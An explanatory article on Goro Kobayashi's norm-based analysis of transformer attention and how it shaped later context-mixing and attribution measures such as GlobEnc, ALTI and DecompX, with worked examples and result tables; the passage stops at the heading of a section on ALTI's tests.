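# How Goro Kobayashi's norm-based analysis shaped later measures of context mixing in transformers

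## Kobayashi's measure of how much one token contributes to another

Norm-based analysis measures how much each part of an input text contributes to the vectors that a transformer computes from it. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information between these vectors, giving each pair of tokens a weight between 0 and 1. In the first years of transformer research, researchers usually looked at these weights to find out which words a model relied on.

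Goro Kobayashi, a researcher at Tohoku University in Japan, wrote *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) with Kuribayashi and two other colleagues to argue against this practice. An attention weight is only the factor by which the model multiplies a vector before adding it to others, so a large weight on a very short vector adds very little. The researchers proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the vector the model actually adds, and a year later they extended the method to the components around attention. Four later measures, GlobEnc, ALTI, Value Zeroing and DecompX, are based on this argument or its algebra, each with one part changed.

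### What a layer does to a token's vector

A transformer layer consists of an attention block, where information passes between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

Inside the attention block, several attention heads run in parallel. BERT-base, the version of Google's 2018 language model BERT used in most of the early research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j. The softmax function turns these products into attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds up the weighted value vectors and multiplies the sum by another matrix, the output matrix. The output of attention is the sum of the heads' outputs.

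The residual connection then adds the token's old vector to the attention output, so the layer updates the vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The feed-forward network comes last. It consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them, and has its own residual connection and layer normalization.

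BERT uses that order, but current models normalize earlier. The Qwen-2.5 models, for instance, normalize before attention and again before the feed-forward network, and the outputs of both go directly into the residual sum (*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, 2025).

### Weight times length

Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the output matrix can move inside the sum over tokens. The output of a head for token i then reads

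yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O.

Here W_V and b_V are the matrix and bias that produce the value vector, and W_O is the output matrix. The transformed vector f(xⱼ) depends only on token j, while the weight αᵢⱼ depends on both tokens. The output is exactly a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and Kobayashi and colleagues took the length of each, ‖αᵢⱼf(xⱼ)‖, as that token's contribution. For a layer with several heads, they sum a token's weighted vectors over the heads before taking the length.

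A small example shows how far weights and norms can part. It has one head, two dimensions, and neither a residual connection nor layer normalization. (In two dimensions layer normalization would be useless anyway, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns every vector with unequal entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

| Token | Attention weight α | Transformed vector f(x) | Weighted vector αf(x) | Norm |
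|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.5, 0) | (0.35, 0) | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, −4) | (0, −0.4) | 0.4 |

The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.35, 0.2). Token A receives 70% of the attention but ranks last by norm, while B ranks first with 20%. The vectors of B and C point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Their norms do not capture this cancellation, an objection that ALTI later took as its starting point.

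Gradients, the other common tool at the time, have the same problem. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. For a sum such as b = Σka, the gradient with respect to a is k, whatever the size of a. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore argued that estimating contributions from such gradients ignores the size of a, as reading weights alone does. They also compared their measure with "effective attention", which Gino Brunner and colleagues published in 2020 and which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. On short inputs, effective attention is identical to the raw weights, whereas the norms differ from the weights at any input length.

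The measure is useful only if transformed vectors differ in length in practice, because norms would otherwise rank tokens exactly as weights do. In BERT-base, the standard deviation of ‖f(x)‖ within a head was on average 22% of its mean. The vectors that enter attention vary less, by about 12%, because a layer normalization has just rescaled them. Most of the spread therefore comes from f, which stretches some directions more than others.

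### BERT's attention to the separator token

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to a puzzling result from the year before. BERT's input includes a special separator token (SEP) after each passage of text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator. If attention were spread evenly, a token that occurs twice in a sequence of 128 would get about 1/64. More than 90% of the separator's own attention also goes to separator tokens. This counts against the explanation that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to read, since its attention should then be spread across the passage.

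Clark and colleagues suspected that attention to the separator was a "no-op", the programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. The attention weights must sum to 1, so a head whose function doesn't apply to a word still has to put that word's attention somewhere. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradients fitted this reading, since from layer 5 on, changing the attention to the separator hardly changed BERT's predictions. It remained unclear how a head can give most of its weight to a token and take almost nothing from it.

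On the same data, 992 Wikipedia sequences of up to 128 tokens each, Kobayashi and colleagues found the large weights on the separator that Clark and colleagues had reported, but the weighted vectors had small norms because short transformed vectors offset the large weights. Across all heads and layers, the rank correlation between the separator's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69. It was −0.34 for the special token at the start of the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Because the −0.69 figure pools heads and layers, it mainly means that the separator's transformed vector tends to be short in heads that attend heavily to it. The short vectors also explain the small gradients, since the derivative of a head's output with respect to αᵢⱼ is the transformed vector f(xⱼ).

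BERT also reduces the contribution of common words, mostly through short transformed vectors and hardly at all through low attention weights, so a study of weights alone would have missed this pattern. The correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. Without special tokens, commas and periods, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

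### The no-op reading in current models

Current language models have no separator like BERT's, but they do have attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first of the text, that receive a great deal of attention though they carry little meaning. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, with Kobayashi as last author, place the 2020 result at the start of this line of research. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that sinks also have short vectors. In five models of the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, the sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary token's in the same head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects similar findings from BERT, image models, Llama and OLMo.

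This is to be expected, because a head that puts all its attention on one token outputs only that token's vector, so the head adds nothing only if that vector is zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves a version of this that also covers heads that put nearly all their attention on one token.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, tested whether the model can do without the sink's vector by setting the first token's value vector to zero. This test is more direct than correlations and lengths, which do not show whether the model needs the vector. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing it only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average changed the mean score over nine benchmarks from 70.36 to 70.38. Zeroing it in every head lowered the mean to 64.10, and the score on the knowledge test MMLU from 75.42 to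 50.27. Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing it in every head negligible, which fits the larger Qwen3-14B, which lost about one point, but hardly fits the 8B model. The no-op reading seems to hold for the heads in which the first token is a strong sink, but not for the first token in general.

Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's short vector is not quite neutral, because it points slightly against the vectors of other tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) builds on the same kind of opposition and argues that sinks actively suppress the small contributions of weakly attended tokens. *Attention Sinks* (2025) keeps the no-op account for the first token but describes sinks later in the text that carry information by marking the tokens that attend to them.

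A test on whole heads supports Kobayashi's more general claim in 2020 that one has to look at what attention adds as well as its weights. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of finding heads that do nothing in 14 language models, and checked each by switching off the heads it identified. The average norm of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer, was the best criterion in 8 of the models and among the best three in 13. On average, more than 12% of heads could be switched off with MMLU accuracy staying within 1% of the original, and criteria based on attention to the first token missed some of these heads. The results support using norms to measure how much a head does, but the study didn't test whether norms correctly divide a head's output among tokens.

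In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues also suggested that designers could build an attention mechanism able to collect almost no information, so that models need not misuse a token to do this. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has such a mechanism. It adds to the softmax denominator a learned term that absorbs attention and, as Fu and colleagues note, has no value vector.

### Word alignment in machine translation

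The second half of the 2020 paper tested the measure against human judgments. A translation model reads a sentence and writes its translation token by token, attending to the source tokens. If attention shows where each translated word comes from, the source word with the highest score should be the one a human annotator would pair with that translated word. Earlier attempts to extract these word alignments from attention weights had given noisy results.

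Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer German-to-English translation system five times from different random starting points. They extracted alignments both when the model produced an English word and one step later, when it read that word as input. The table gives the mean alignment error rates, where lower is better.

| Moment and layer | Attention weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Word as output, mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
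| Word as output, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word as input, mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Word as input, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, reach 28.4 and 21.0 on this task. The norms beat fast_align, but the weights did not. With eight heads per layer instead of four, the gap between the best layers widened, with weights at 38.7 and norms at 26.3.

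Picking the best layer requires the human alignments, which a user would not normally have. With the word as input, the layer with the largest average norm gave the same error rate of 25.0, so a user could also choose the layer by its norms. With the word as output, that rule gave an error rate of 83.0. Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain the difference.

Much of the improvement has the same cause as the separator result. The token that marks the end of the source sentence drew heavy weights but had a short transformed vector, so the weights often pointed to it where the norms pointed to a real word. Another option is to leave such tokens out, as *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends for the translation model NLLB-200, where language tags and punctuation draw excess attention and distort alignments. The 2020 comparison therefore shows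 that norms correct for such tokens without anyone having to list them, but it is weaker evidence of how well norms rank ordinary words. Agreement with human alignments also does not fully measure faithfulness, the degree to which a score reflects what the model used, since a model may translate a word correctly with help from words that no annotator would pair with it.

### Adding the residual connection and layer normalization

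This analysis covers only attention, but the residual connection then adds the token's old vector to the attention output. If that vector is much longer than the output, even an exact account of attention describes only a small part of the result. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) therefore extended the decomposition to the whole attention block in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

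The residual connection is easy, since it is already an addition: the old vector xᵢ joins the terms that belong to token i. Layer normalization looks harder, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. Let y = Σⱼyⱼ be the vector that enters it, with one part yⱼ for each token. Write m(y) for the mean of its entries, s(y) for their standard deviation, γ for the learned weights and β for the learned constant. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits by token. The division splits as well, provided that every part is divided by the same number, the standard deviation of the complete vector. The result is

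LN(y) = Σⱼ g(yⱼ) + β, with g(yⱼ) = γ ⊙ (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y),

where ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension. The equation is exact, and β belongs to no token. But s(y) still depends on all the tokens together. A term g(yⱼ) is token j's part of the sum that the model computed, and not the amount by which the output would change if token j were absent, because then s(y) would change too.

The block is simpler to decompose in models that normalize before attention. These models normalize each token's vector separately before applying f, so the attention output plus the old vector is already a sum with one term per token.

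After splitting the whole block in this way, Kobayashi and colleagues could measure context mixing, which is how much information from other tokens enters a token's vector. They summed all terms from other tokens into one vector and all terms from the token itself, including the residual, into another. The context-mixing ratio is the norm of the first vector divided by the sum of the two norms.

In the three-token example, let A be the token being updated. B and C together contribute (0, 0.6) + (0, −0.4) = (0, 0.2), which has norm 0.2. A's own contribution has norm 0.35, so the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.35), or about 36%. If a residual connection added A's old vector, (1, 0), A's own part would grow to (1.35, 0) and the ratio would drop to 0.2/1.55, about 13%, even though the contributions from attention are unchanged.

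The drop is even larger in real models. The table gives mean ratios on the Wikipedia data. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained differently.

| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the weighted vectors | 85.2% | 87.0% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual assumed equal to attention | 48.6% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
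| Norms, with the measured residual | 22.3% | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual and layer normalization | 18.8% | 14.9% | 16.2% |

The middle row follows Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema, who assumed in 2020 that attention and the residual connection each contribute half of the output. Its values are therefore half of those in the first row, but the measured residual contribution is far from half. The final figure for BERT-base is stable. It stayed between 18.3% and 18.8% on four datasets, and 25 copies of the model trained from different random seeds averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Very small models mix more, up to 37.3% in the two-layer BERT-tiny.

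Kobayashi and colleagues gave two reasons why the attention output is so short. They estimated that the attention matrices shrink a random vector on average to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, and that large weights on short vectors shorten the output further. The shrinking by the matrices cannot be essential, because by the same estimate the matrices of RoBERTa-base lengthen vectors by a factor of 1.30, yet its ratio is lower than that of BERT-base. Layer normalization lowers the ratio a little more in most models, because its learned weights favor the dimensions in which the residual is strong.

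### What a low mixing ratio means for attention

Several earlier studies had removed attention heads, or replaced their learned weights with uniform ones, and lost little accuracy. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that the low ratio might explain this, since attention mostly contributes little compared with the residual connection. They also noted that a low ratio suits BERT's training. BERT learns to restore words hidden behind a mask token, but most tokens in a text are not hidden, and for those the model only has to reproduce its input. Models that predict the next word have a different task, so this point about training does not directly apply to them.

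Attention can matter a great deal even when the mixing ratio is low. Mask tokens are the clearest example. A mask token's own vector holds no information about which word it hides, so any information about that word must come through attention. Yet in the middle and later layers the mixing ratio for mask tokens was only 19% to 30%, against 15% to 20% for tokens overall. A contribution that makes up a quarter of the total by length can still determine the prediction entirely. Length does not measure how much later layers use a vector, and the work on Value Zeroing later criticized the ratio for this reason.

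The 2021 analysis also leaves out the feed-forward network, which Kobayashi took up in a later paper, and treats each layer separately. In newer models, too, later layers change a token's vector less. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the norms of what attention and feed-forward networks add to a token's vector in Llama 3.1 70B, relative to the norm of that vector, and found a sharp drop near the middle of the network, with an exception for the last few layers. Small changes still accumulate across layers: if each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's own information and took the rest from other tokens, and none of the lost information returned, only about 8% would remain at the end. This calculation treats ratios of lengths as shares of information, an assumption close to the one behind rollout, which multiplies the token-to-token scores of successive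 layers to get scores for the whole model.

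## GlobEnc and DecompX, from one layer to the whole model

Kobayashi's scores describe one layer at a time. This is enough in the first layer, where each vector still belongs to a single token, but from the second layer on, every vector is a mixture of tokens. A high score for the word "film" in layer 8 means that layer 8 drew on the vector at that word's position, which by then may contain a good deal of the surrounding words. To measure how much each input token contributed to the model's output, researchers have to combine the layers. GlobEnc does this by multiplying the scores across layers, while DecompX carries the vectors themselves through the model.

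### Rollout

GlobEnc combines layers using rollout, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). Rollout treats the model as a network of paths. Each token in a layer is connected to every token in the layer below, and the weight of each connection is the share of information that passes along it. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share that arrives by that path, and summing over all paths between two tokens gives the total. This is the same as multiplying the layers' score matrices.

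The residual connection needs a place in these matrices. A layer adds the attention output to the old vectors, so Abnar and Zuidema added the identity matrix I to the matrix of attention weights W, averaged over heads, and halved the sum so that each row still adds up to 1:

Â = 0.5W + 0.5I, and R_ℓ = Â_ℓ R_(ℓ−1) for the scores up to layer ℓ.

Suppose all three tokens in the earlier example spread their attention as A does, with 0.7 on A, 0.2 on B and 0.1 on C, in two successive layers. Information from B can reach A in three ways. It can enter A in the first layer and stay there (0.85 × 0.10), stay in B and enter A in the second layer (0.10 × 0.60), or go through C (0.05 × 0.10). These three products add up to 0.15.

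Rollout's factor of 0.5 gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured a mixing ratio of about 19% in BERT-base. Over 12 layers, the path that stays at one token has a weight of 0.5¹², or about 0.02%, under rollout and 0.81¹², or about 8%, under the measured ratio. These figures are only illustrative because they count the direct path alone.

Abnar and Zuidema first tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a sentence needs a singular or plural verb. They replaced one input token at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, rollout was hardly better than raw weights, with correlations with input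 gradients of 0.13 and 0.09 respectively.

They also warned that rollout would favor the first tokens in models where each token attends only to earlier ones, as in nearly all current language models. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in small Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models, where rollout scores concentrate on a few unimportant tokens and are hard to tell apart from one sentence to another. Rollout is still in use, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers.

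### GlobEnc: norms in place of weights

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, kept rollout but fed it norms. They credited Kobayashi's papers with showing that norms should be "an indispensable part of any attention-based analysis". Their procedure extends the 2021 decomposition to the end of the layer:

1. Split the output of the attention block, including its residual connection and layer normalization, into one vector per input token of the layer.
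2. Pass these vectors unchanged along the second residual connection, and leave out what the feed-forward network adds to them.
3. Split the second layer normalization in the same way as the first.
4. Take the length of each vector, which gives a token-to-token matrix for the layer.
5. Multiply the matrices of all layers. The 0.5 is no longer necessary, because the norms already include the measured residual.

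GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward network because the network's activation function, the non-linear step between its two matrices, does not distribute over a sum. The network still affects the result indirectly, since the standard deviation in the second layer normalization comes from the complete vector, which includes the network's output.

BERT classifiers predict from the final vector of the special token at the start of the input, so that token's row in the multiplied matrix holds one score for each input token. Modarressi and colleagues compared these scores with gradient-times-input saliency, which multiplies a token's input vector, dimension by dimension, by the gradient of the correct class's score and takes the length of the result. The table gives mean rank correlations for BERT-base on three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another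 (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain). Every row uses rollout.

| Scores in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured mixing ratio | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, measured residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
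| Norms, residual and first layer normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Norms, residual and both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Norms outperform weights in every like-for-like comparison, and the measured residual matters about as much as the norms do. Rollout also gives a large gain only when the residual is accurate. On SST-2, the last layer's norms alone reach 0.40 without the residual and 0.41 with it. Rollout raises these scores to 0.44 and 0.73, respectively.

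The row that includes only the first layer normalization has a far worse result, even though it accounts for more of the layer. Modarressi and colleagues looked for an explanation in the learned weights that each normalization applies to each dimension. Both sets of weights contain outliers, at least three standard deviations from the mean, and these are strongly negatively correlated, so where one normalization stretches a dimension, the other tends to shrink it. They speculate that the two effects partly cancel, so that an analysis has to include both or neither. If so, a norm taken between the two normalizations, as in the 2021 measure, mostly reflects a few dimensions that the layer is about to rescale. The same scores also did worst in a layer-by-layer comparison with gradients, so rollout does not explain the poor result.

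The correlations show that GlobEnc agrees with gradient-times-input, which is itself an attribution method. This agreement is useful if gradient-times-input correctly identifies what the model used. Modarressi and colleagues dropped this test in their next paper, and gradient-times-input scored poorly on the test that replaced it.

### DecompX: carrying the vectors

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) stopped using rollout. It described Kobayashi's 2020 paper as "one of the first attempts at Transformer decomposition" and extended the decomposition to the whole model.

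They object that rollout reduces each vector to a single number before the next layer has used it. In the three-token example with the residual connection, A's new vector is the sum of (1.35, 0) from A itself, (0, 0.6) from B and (0, −0.4) from C. Measured by length, B supplies 26% and C 17%. If the next layer uses only the first dimension, nothing from B or C gets any further, but rollout still multiplies their 26% and 17% into the next layer's scores because the percentages don't include direction.

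DecompX keeps the vectors instead. At every layer, the vector of token i is a sum xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ, where k runs over the tokens of the original input and not over the inputs of the current layer. At the start, each token's vector consists only of its own part. Attention then mixes the parts with the same weights as the full vectors:

zᵢ←ₖ = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼ←ₖ Wʰ,

where Wʰ combines the value and output matrices of head h. The residual connection adds old parts to new ones, and layer normalization splits as before. The constants that the model adds along the way, its biases, belong to no token. DecompX divides them among the parts according to the absolute value of each part's dot product with the bias.

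In the feed-forward network, the activation function f, unlike the matrices, does not distribute over the parts. Modarressi and colleagues replaced f, for each neuron and each input, with a straight line through the origin and the point the neuron reached. If s is the neuron's total input, the slope is f(s)/s, and each token's part is multiplied by that slope. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. If it receives 3 from B and −2 from C, the total is 1, the output is 1 and the slope is 1, so B is credited with 3 and C with −2. If it receives 2 from B and −3 from C, the output is 0 and both are credited with 0, even though B raised the total. The parts always add up to the true output, but there are other ways to divide it.

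DecompX uses the same technique to take the parts through the classification head, the small network that turns BERT's final vector into one score per class. There each part becomes a single number for each class, so DecompX needs no norm at the end. Unlike a norm, this number can be negative, which shows that a token counts against the class. If a class score were the dot product of A's vector with (1, 2), A would contribute 1.35, B 1.2 and C −0.8, for a total score of 1.75.

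### The masking test

To test the scores, Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. AOPC is this fall averaged over different shares of masked tokens, and higher is better. The table shows the results for BERT-base and adds a question-answering task (QNLI). *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposed ALTI, which also uses rollout but replaces norms with distances.

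| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
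| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX had the best results on every task. It also did best when only the top-ranked tokens were kept. With 10% of the tokens, its accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the best other vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient-based one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can score well on such tests merely because it leaves more of the input intact. This is less of a concern here because every method had to mask the same share of tokens.

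In the last row, however, DecompX lacks the classification head and has to use norms. It then differs from GlobEnc with the feed-forward network mainly in carrying vectors instead of using rollout. DecompX is worse on SST-2, at 0.288 against 0.326, but better on the other three tasks by 0.03 to 0.06. Carrying the vectors therefore brings only a modest gain alone. Most of DecompX's lead on SST-2 and HateXplain comes from the classification head, which rollout cannot include because it has no vectors to pass through the head.

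The head probably helps so much because it adds signs. The test measures how well a method identifies tokens that support the predicted class, but a norm also gives a high rank to tokens that oppose it. The gradient methods in the table also lacked signs, because Modarressi and colleagues took the length of each token's gradient vector, so they were easier to beat than signed gradient scores would have been.

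### Feed-forward networks in norm-based maps

Kobayashi returned to the feed-forward network in the same year. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied what the network does to the mixture of tokens within a layer. The network holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. It never moves information between tokens, but because each vector it receives is already a mixture, the network can amplify one token's part and shrink another's.

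To split the activation function, they used integrated gradients, a method that moves the inputs from zero to their actual values in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. They contrast this exact split with DecompX, which they say uses a "coarse linear approximation". For the activation function itself, though, the two coincide. The function depends only on the sum s of the parts, so the integral for a part xⱼ is

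xⱼ ∫₀¹ f′(ts) dt = xⱼ f(s)/s, given that f(0) = 0,

which is DecompX's slope. The real differences are that Kobayashi and colleagues keep the biases as a separate term and study single layers, while DecompX shares the biases out and covers the whole model.

They compared the token-to-token maps before and after each component in 11 BERT-type models and in two small models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. The feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, with the largest effects in BERT's layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. It tended to strengthen links between pieces of the same word and between words of a fixed expression. In GPT-2's layer 3, for example, it amplified the contribution of "rather" to "than". The amplification correlated only weakly, at 0.06 to 0.14, with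 how often two words occur together. The linguistic categories are less certain, because one of the researchers assigned them by hand to the 50 most amplified pairs per layer.

The residual connection and layer normalization cancel much of this change before the next layer's attention. In most layers, the residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. The next layer normalization then shrinks the few dimensions in which that output is largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalization weights, the network's average effect on the map fell to 0.09 in BERT and to almost nothing (0.02) in GPT-2.

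This cancellation may explain why leaving the network out of GlobEnc made so little difference. Adding it raised AOPC on SST-2 only from 0.307 to 0.326. But removing it from DecompX lowered AOPC on SST-2 from 0.627 to 0.494, though it barely lowered it on QNLI. A contribution with a small norm can still matter if the classification head is sensitive to its direction. Similarly, predictions for mask tokens depend on attention even though those tokens have a low mixing ratio.

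### Decomposition in larger models

Modarressi and colleagues applied DecompX to text classifiers but lacked the computing resources to evaluate it on models such as GPT-2. In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) developed a similar decomposition for models that predict the next word. It has one vector per input token and a separate term for the biases.

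Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, applied the idea to Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters. Unlike DecompX, DePass divides each feed-forward neuron's output by a softmax over the parts' inputs to the neuron. If B contributes 3 to the input, C contributes −2, and the neuron outputs 1, DecompX credits B and C with 3 and −2, while DePass credits them with 0.993 and 0.007. Both pairs sum to 1, so checking the sum can't show which division is better. The softmax also gives a share to a token that contributed nothing to the neuron's input, since e⁰ is 1.

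In Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than masking those chosen by rollout or gradient methods. When only the top-ranked tokens remained, the methods were about equal. DecompX was not among the baselines. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues put false statements into prompts and used DePass to find the tokens that activated a detector of untruthfulness. Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.3% of one set of factual questions correctly with the false statements, 59.2% after they masked these tokens, and 60.6% without the statements. An earlier masking method reached 16.0%. On a second set of questions, the earlier method did better than DePass with both Qwen2 models.

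*FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) also used GlobEnc and DecompX to shorten prompts for large language models. It computed their scores in BERT and deleted low-scoring tokens from the other models' prompts. With half the tokens left, Llama-3 8B's accuracy in sentiment classification was 92.1% using GlobEnc and 86.8% using DecompX, compared with 94.9% for full prompts. In mathematical reasoning, deleting only 20% of the tokens cut the success rate from 78.6% to 50.0% with GlobEnc, 65.2% with DecompX, and 74.0% with LLMLingua-2, a program made for shortening prompts. The experiment tests whether words that are important in BERT are also useful to another model, not whether the scores are faithful.

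Rollout and all these decompositions treat the attention weights as fixed. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, call this a simplifying assumption, along with the fixed standard deviation in layer normalization. But a token also influences the result through its query and key, which help determine how much attention every other token gets. If one word makes the model attend to another, a decomposition with fixed weights credits only the word whose vector the model then adds. AttnLRP, a method from 2024 that passes the prediction score backward through the model, also assigns credit to queries and keys.

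## ALTI and the objection that length ignores direction

Norm-based analysis scores each vector in the attention sum by its length alone, but the sum also depends on the vectors' directions. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, yet both get high scores. A vector can even shorten the output by pointing against the others. In the three-token example, the norms of the weighted vectors add up to 1.35, while the output, (0.35, 0.2), has a length of only 0.40. Most of the difference comes from B and C, whose vectors, (0, 0.6) and (0, −0.4), largely cancel.

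Removing one token's vector while keeping everything else the same moves the output by exactly that vector's norm, which is 0.6 for B. But the norms of single vectors do not determine the effect of removing several at once. Removing both B and C, the two tokens with the largest norms, moves the output by only 0.2, less than removing A alone (0.35).

### ALTI: distance from the output

ALTI, the method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, keeps Kobayashi's 2021 decomposition of the attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalization, but scores the resulting vectors differently. Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for not using the Euclidean norm.

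The first is direction. The vectors that represent tokens inside a transformer tend to point the same way, so the cosine similarity of two random ones is often close to 1. (It is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) On 500 samples from SST-2, the vectors in the decomposition pointed in much more varied directions, almost at random in the first layers. They can therefore cancel more, which makes length a less fair measure.

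The second reason is that a few dimensions of these models have unusually large values, and the Euclidean norm squares them. Suppose a vector has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1. The large entry makes up half of the squared length but only 9% of the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values.

ALTI therefore uses L1 lengths, and it measures how close each vector is to the output. Let y be the output of the attention block for one token, and tⱼ the part of it that the decomposition assigns to token j. Then

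dⱼ = ‖y − tⱼ‖₁, and cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − dₖ).

The closer tⱼ is to the output, the higher its score. A vector whose distance from the output exceeds the output's length scores zero. Dividing each token's scores by their sum makes them add up to 1, and rollout then combines the scores across layers.

Computing ‖y‖₁ − dⱼ one dimension at a time shows how it takes direction into account. Where tⱼ has the same sign as the output and is no larger in magnitude, the formula adds the magnitude of tⱼ. Where tⱼ has the opposite sign, the formula subtracts that magnitude. Where tⱼ has the same sign but a larger magnitude, the formula adds the output's magnitude and subtracts the excess.

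In the example, A gets 0.35. B overshoots in the second dimension, with 0.6 against the output's 0.2, so it gets 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. C points the wrong way and gets −0.4. After the cut-off at zero, the scores are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. Scoring C at zero resolves the objection that length ignores direction, but the zero for B is harder to defend, because B is the only reason the output's second entry is positive, and it overshoots only because C partly cancels it.

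### How ALTI did in tests

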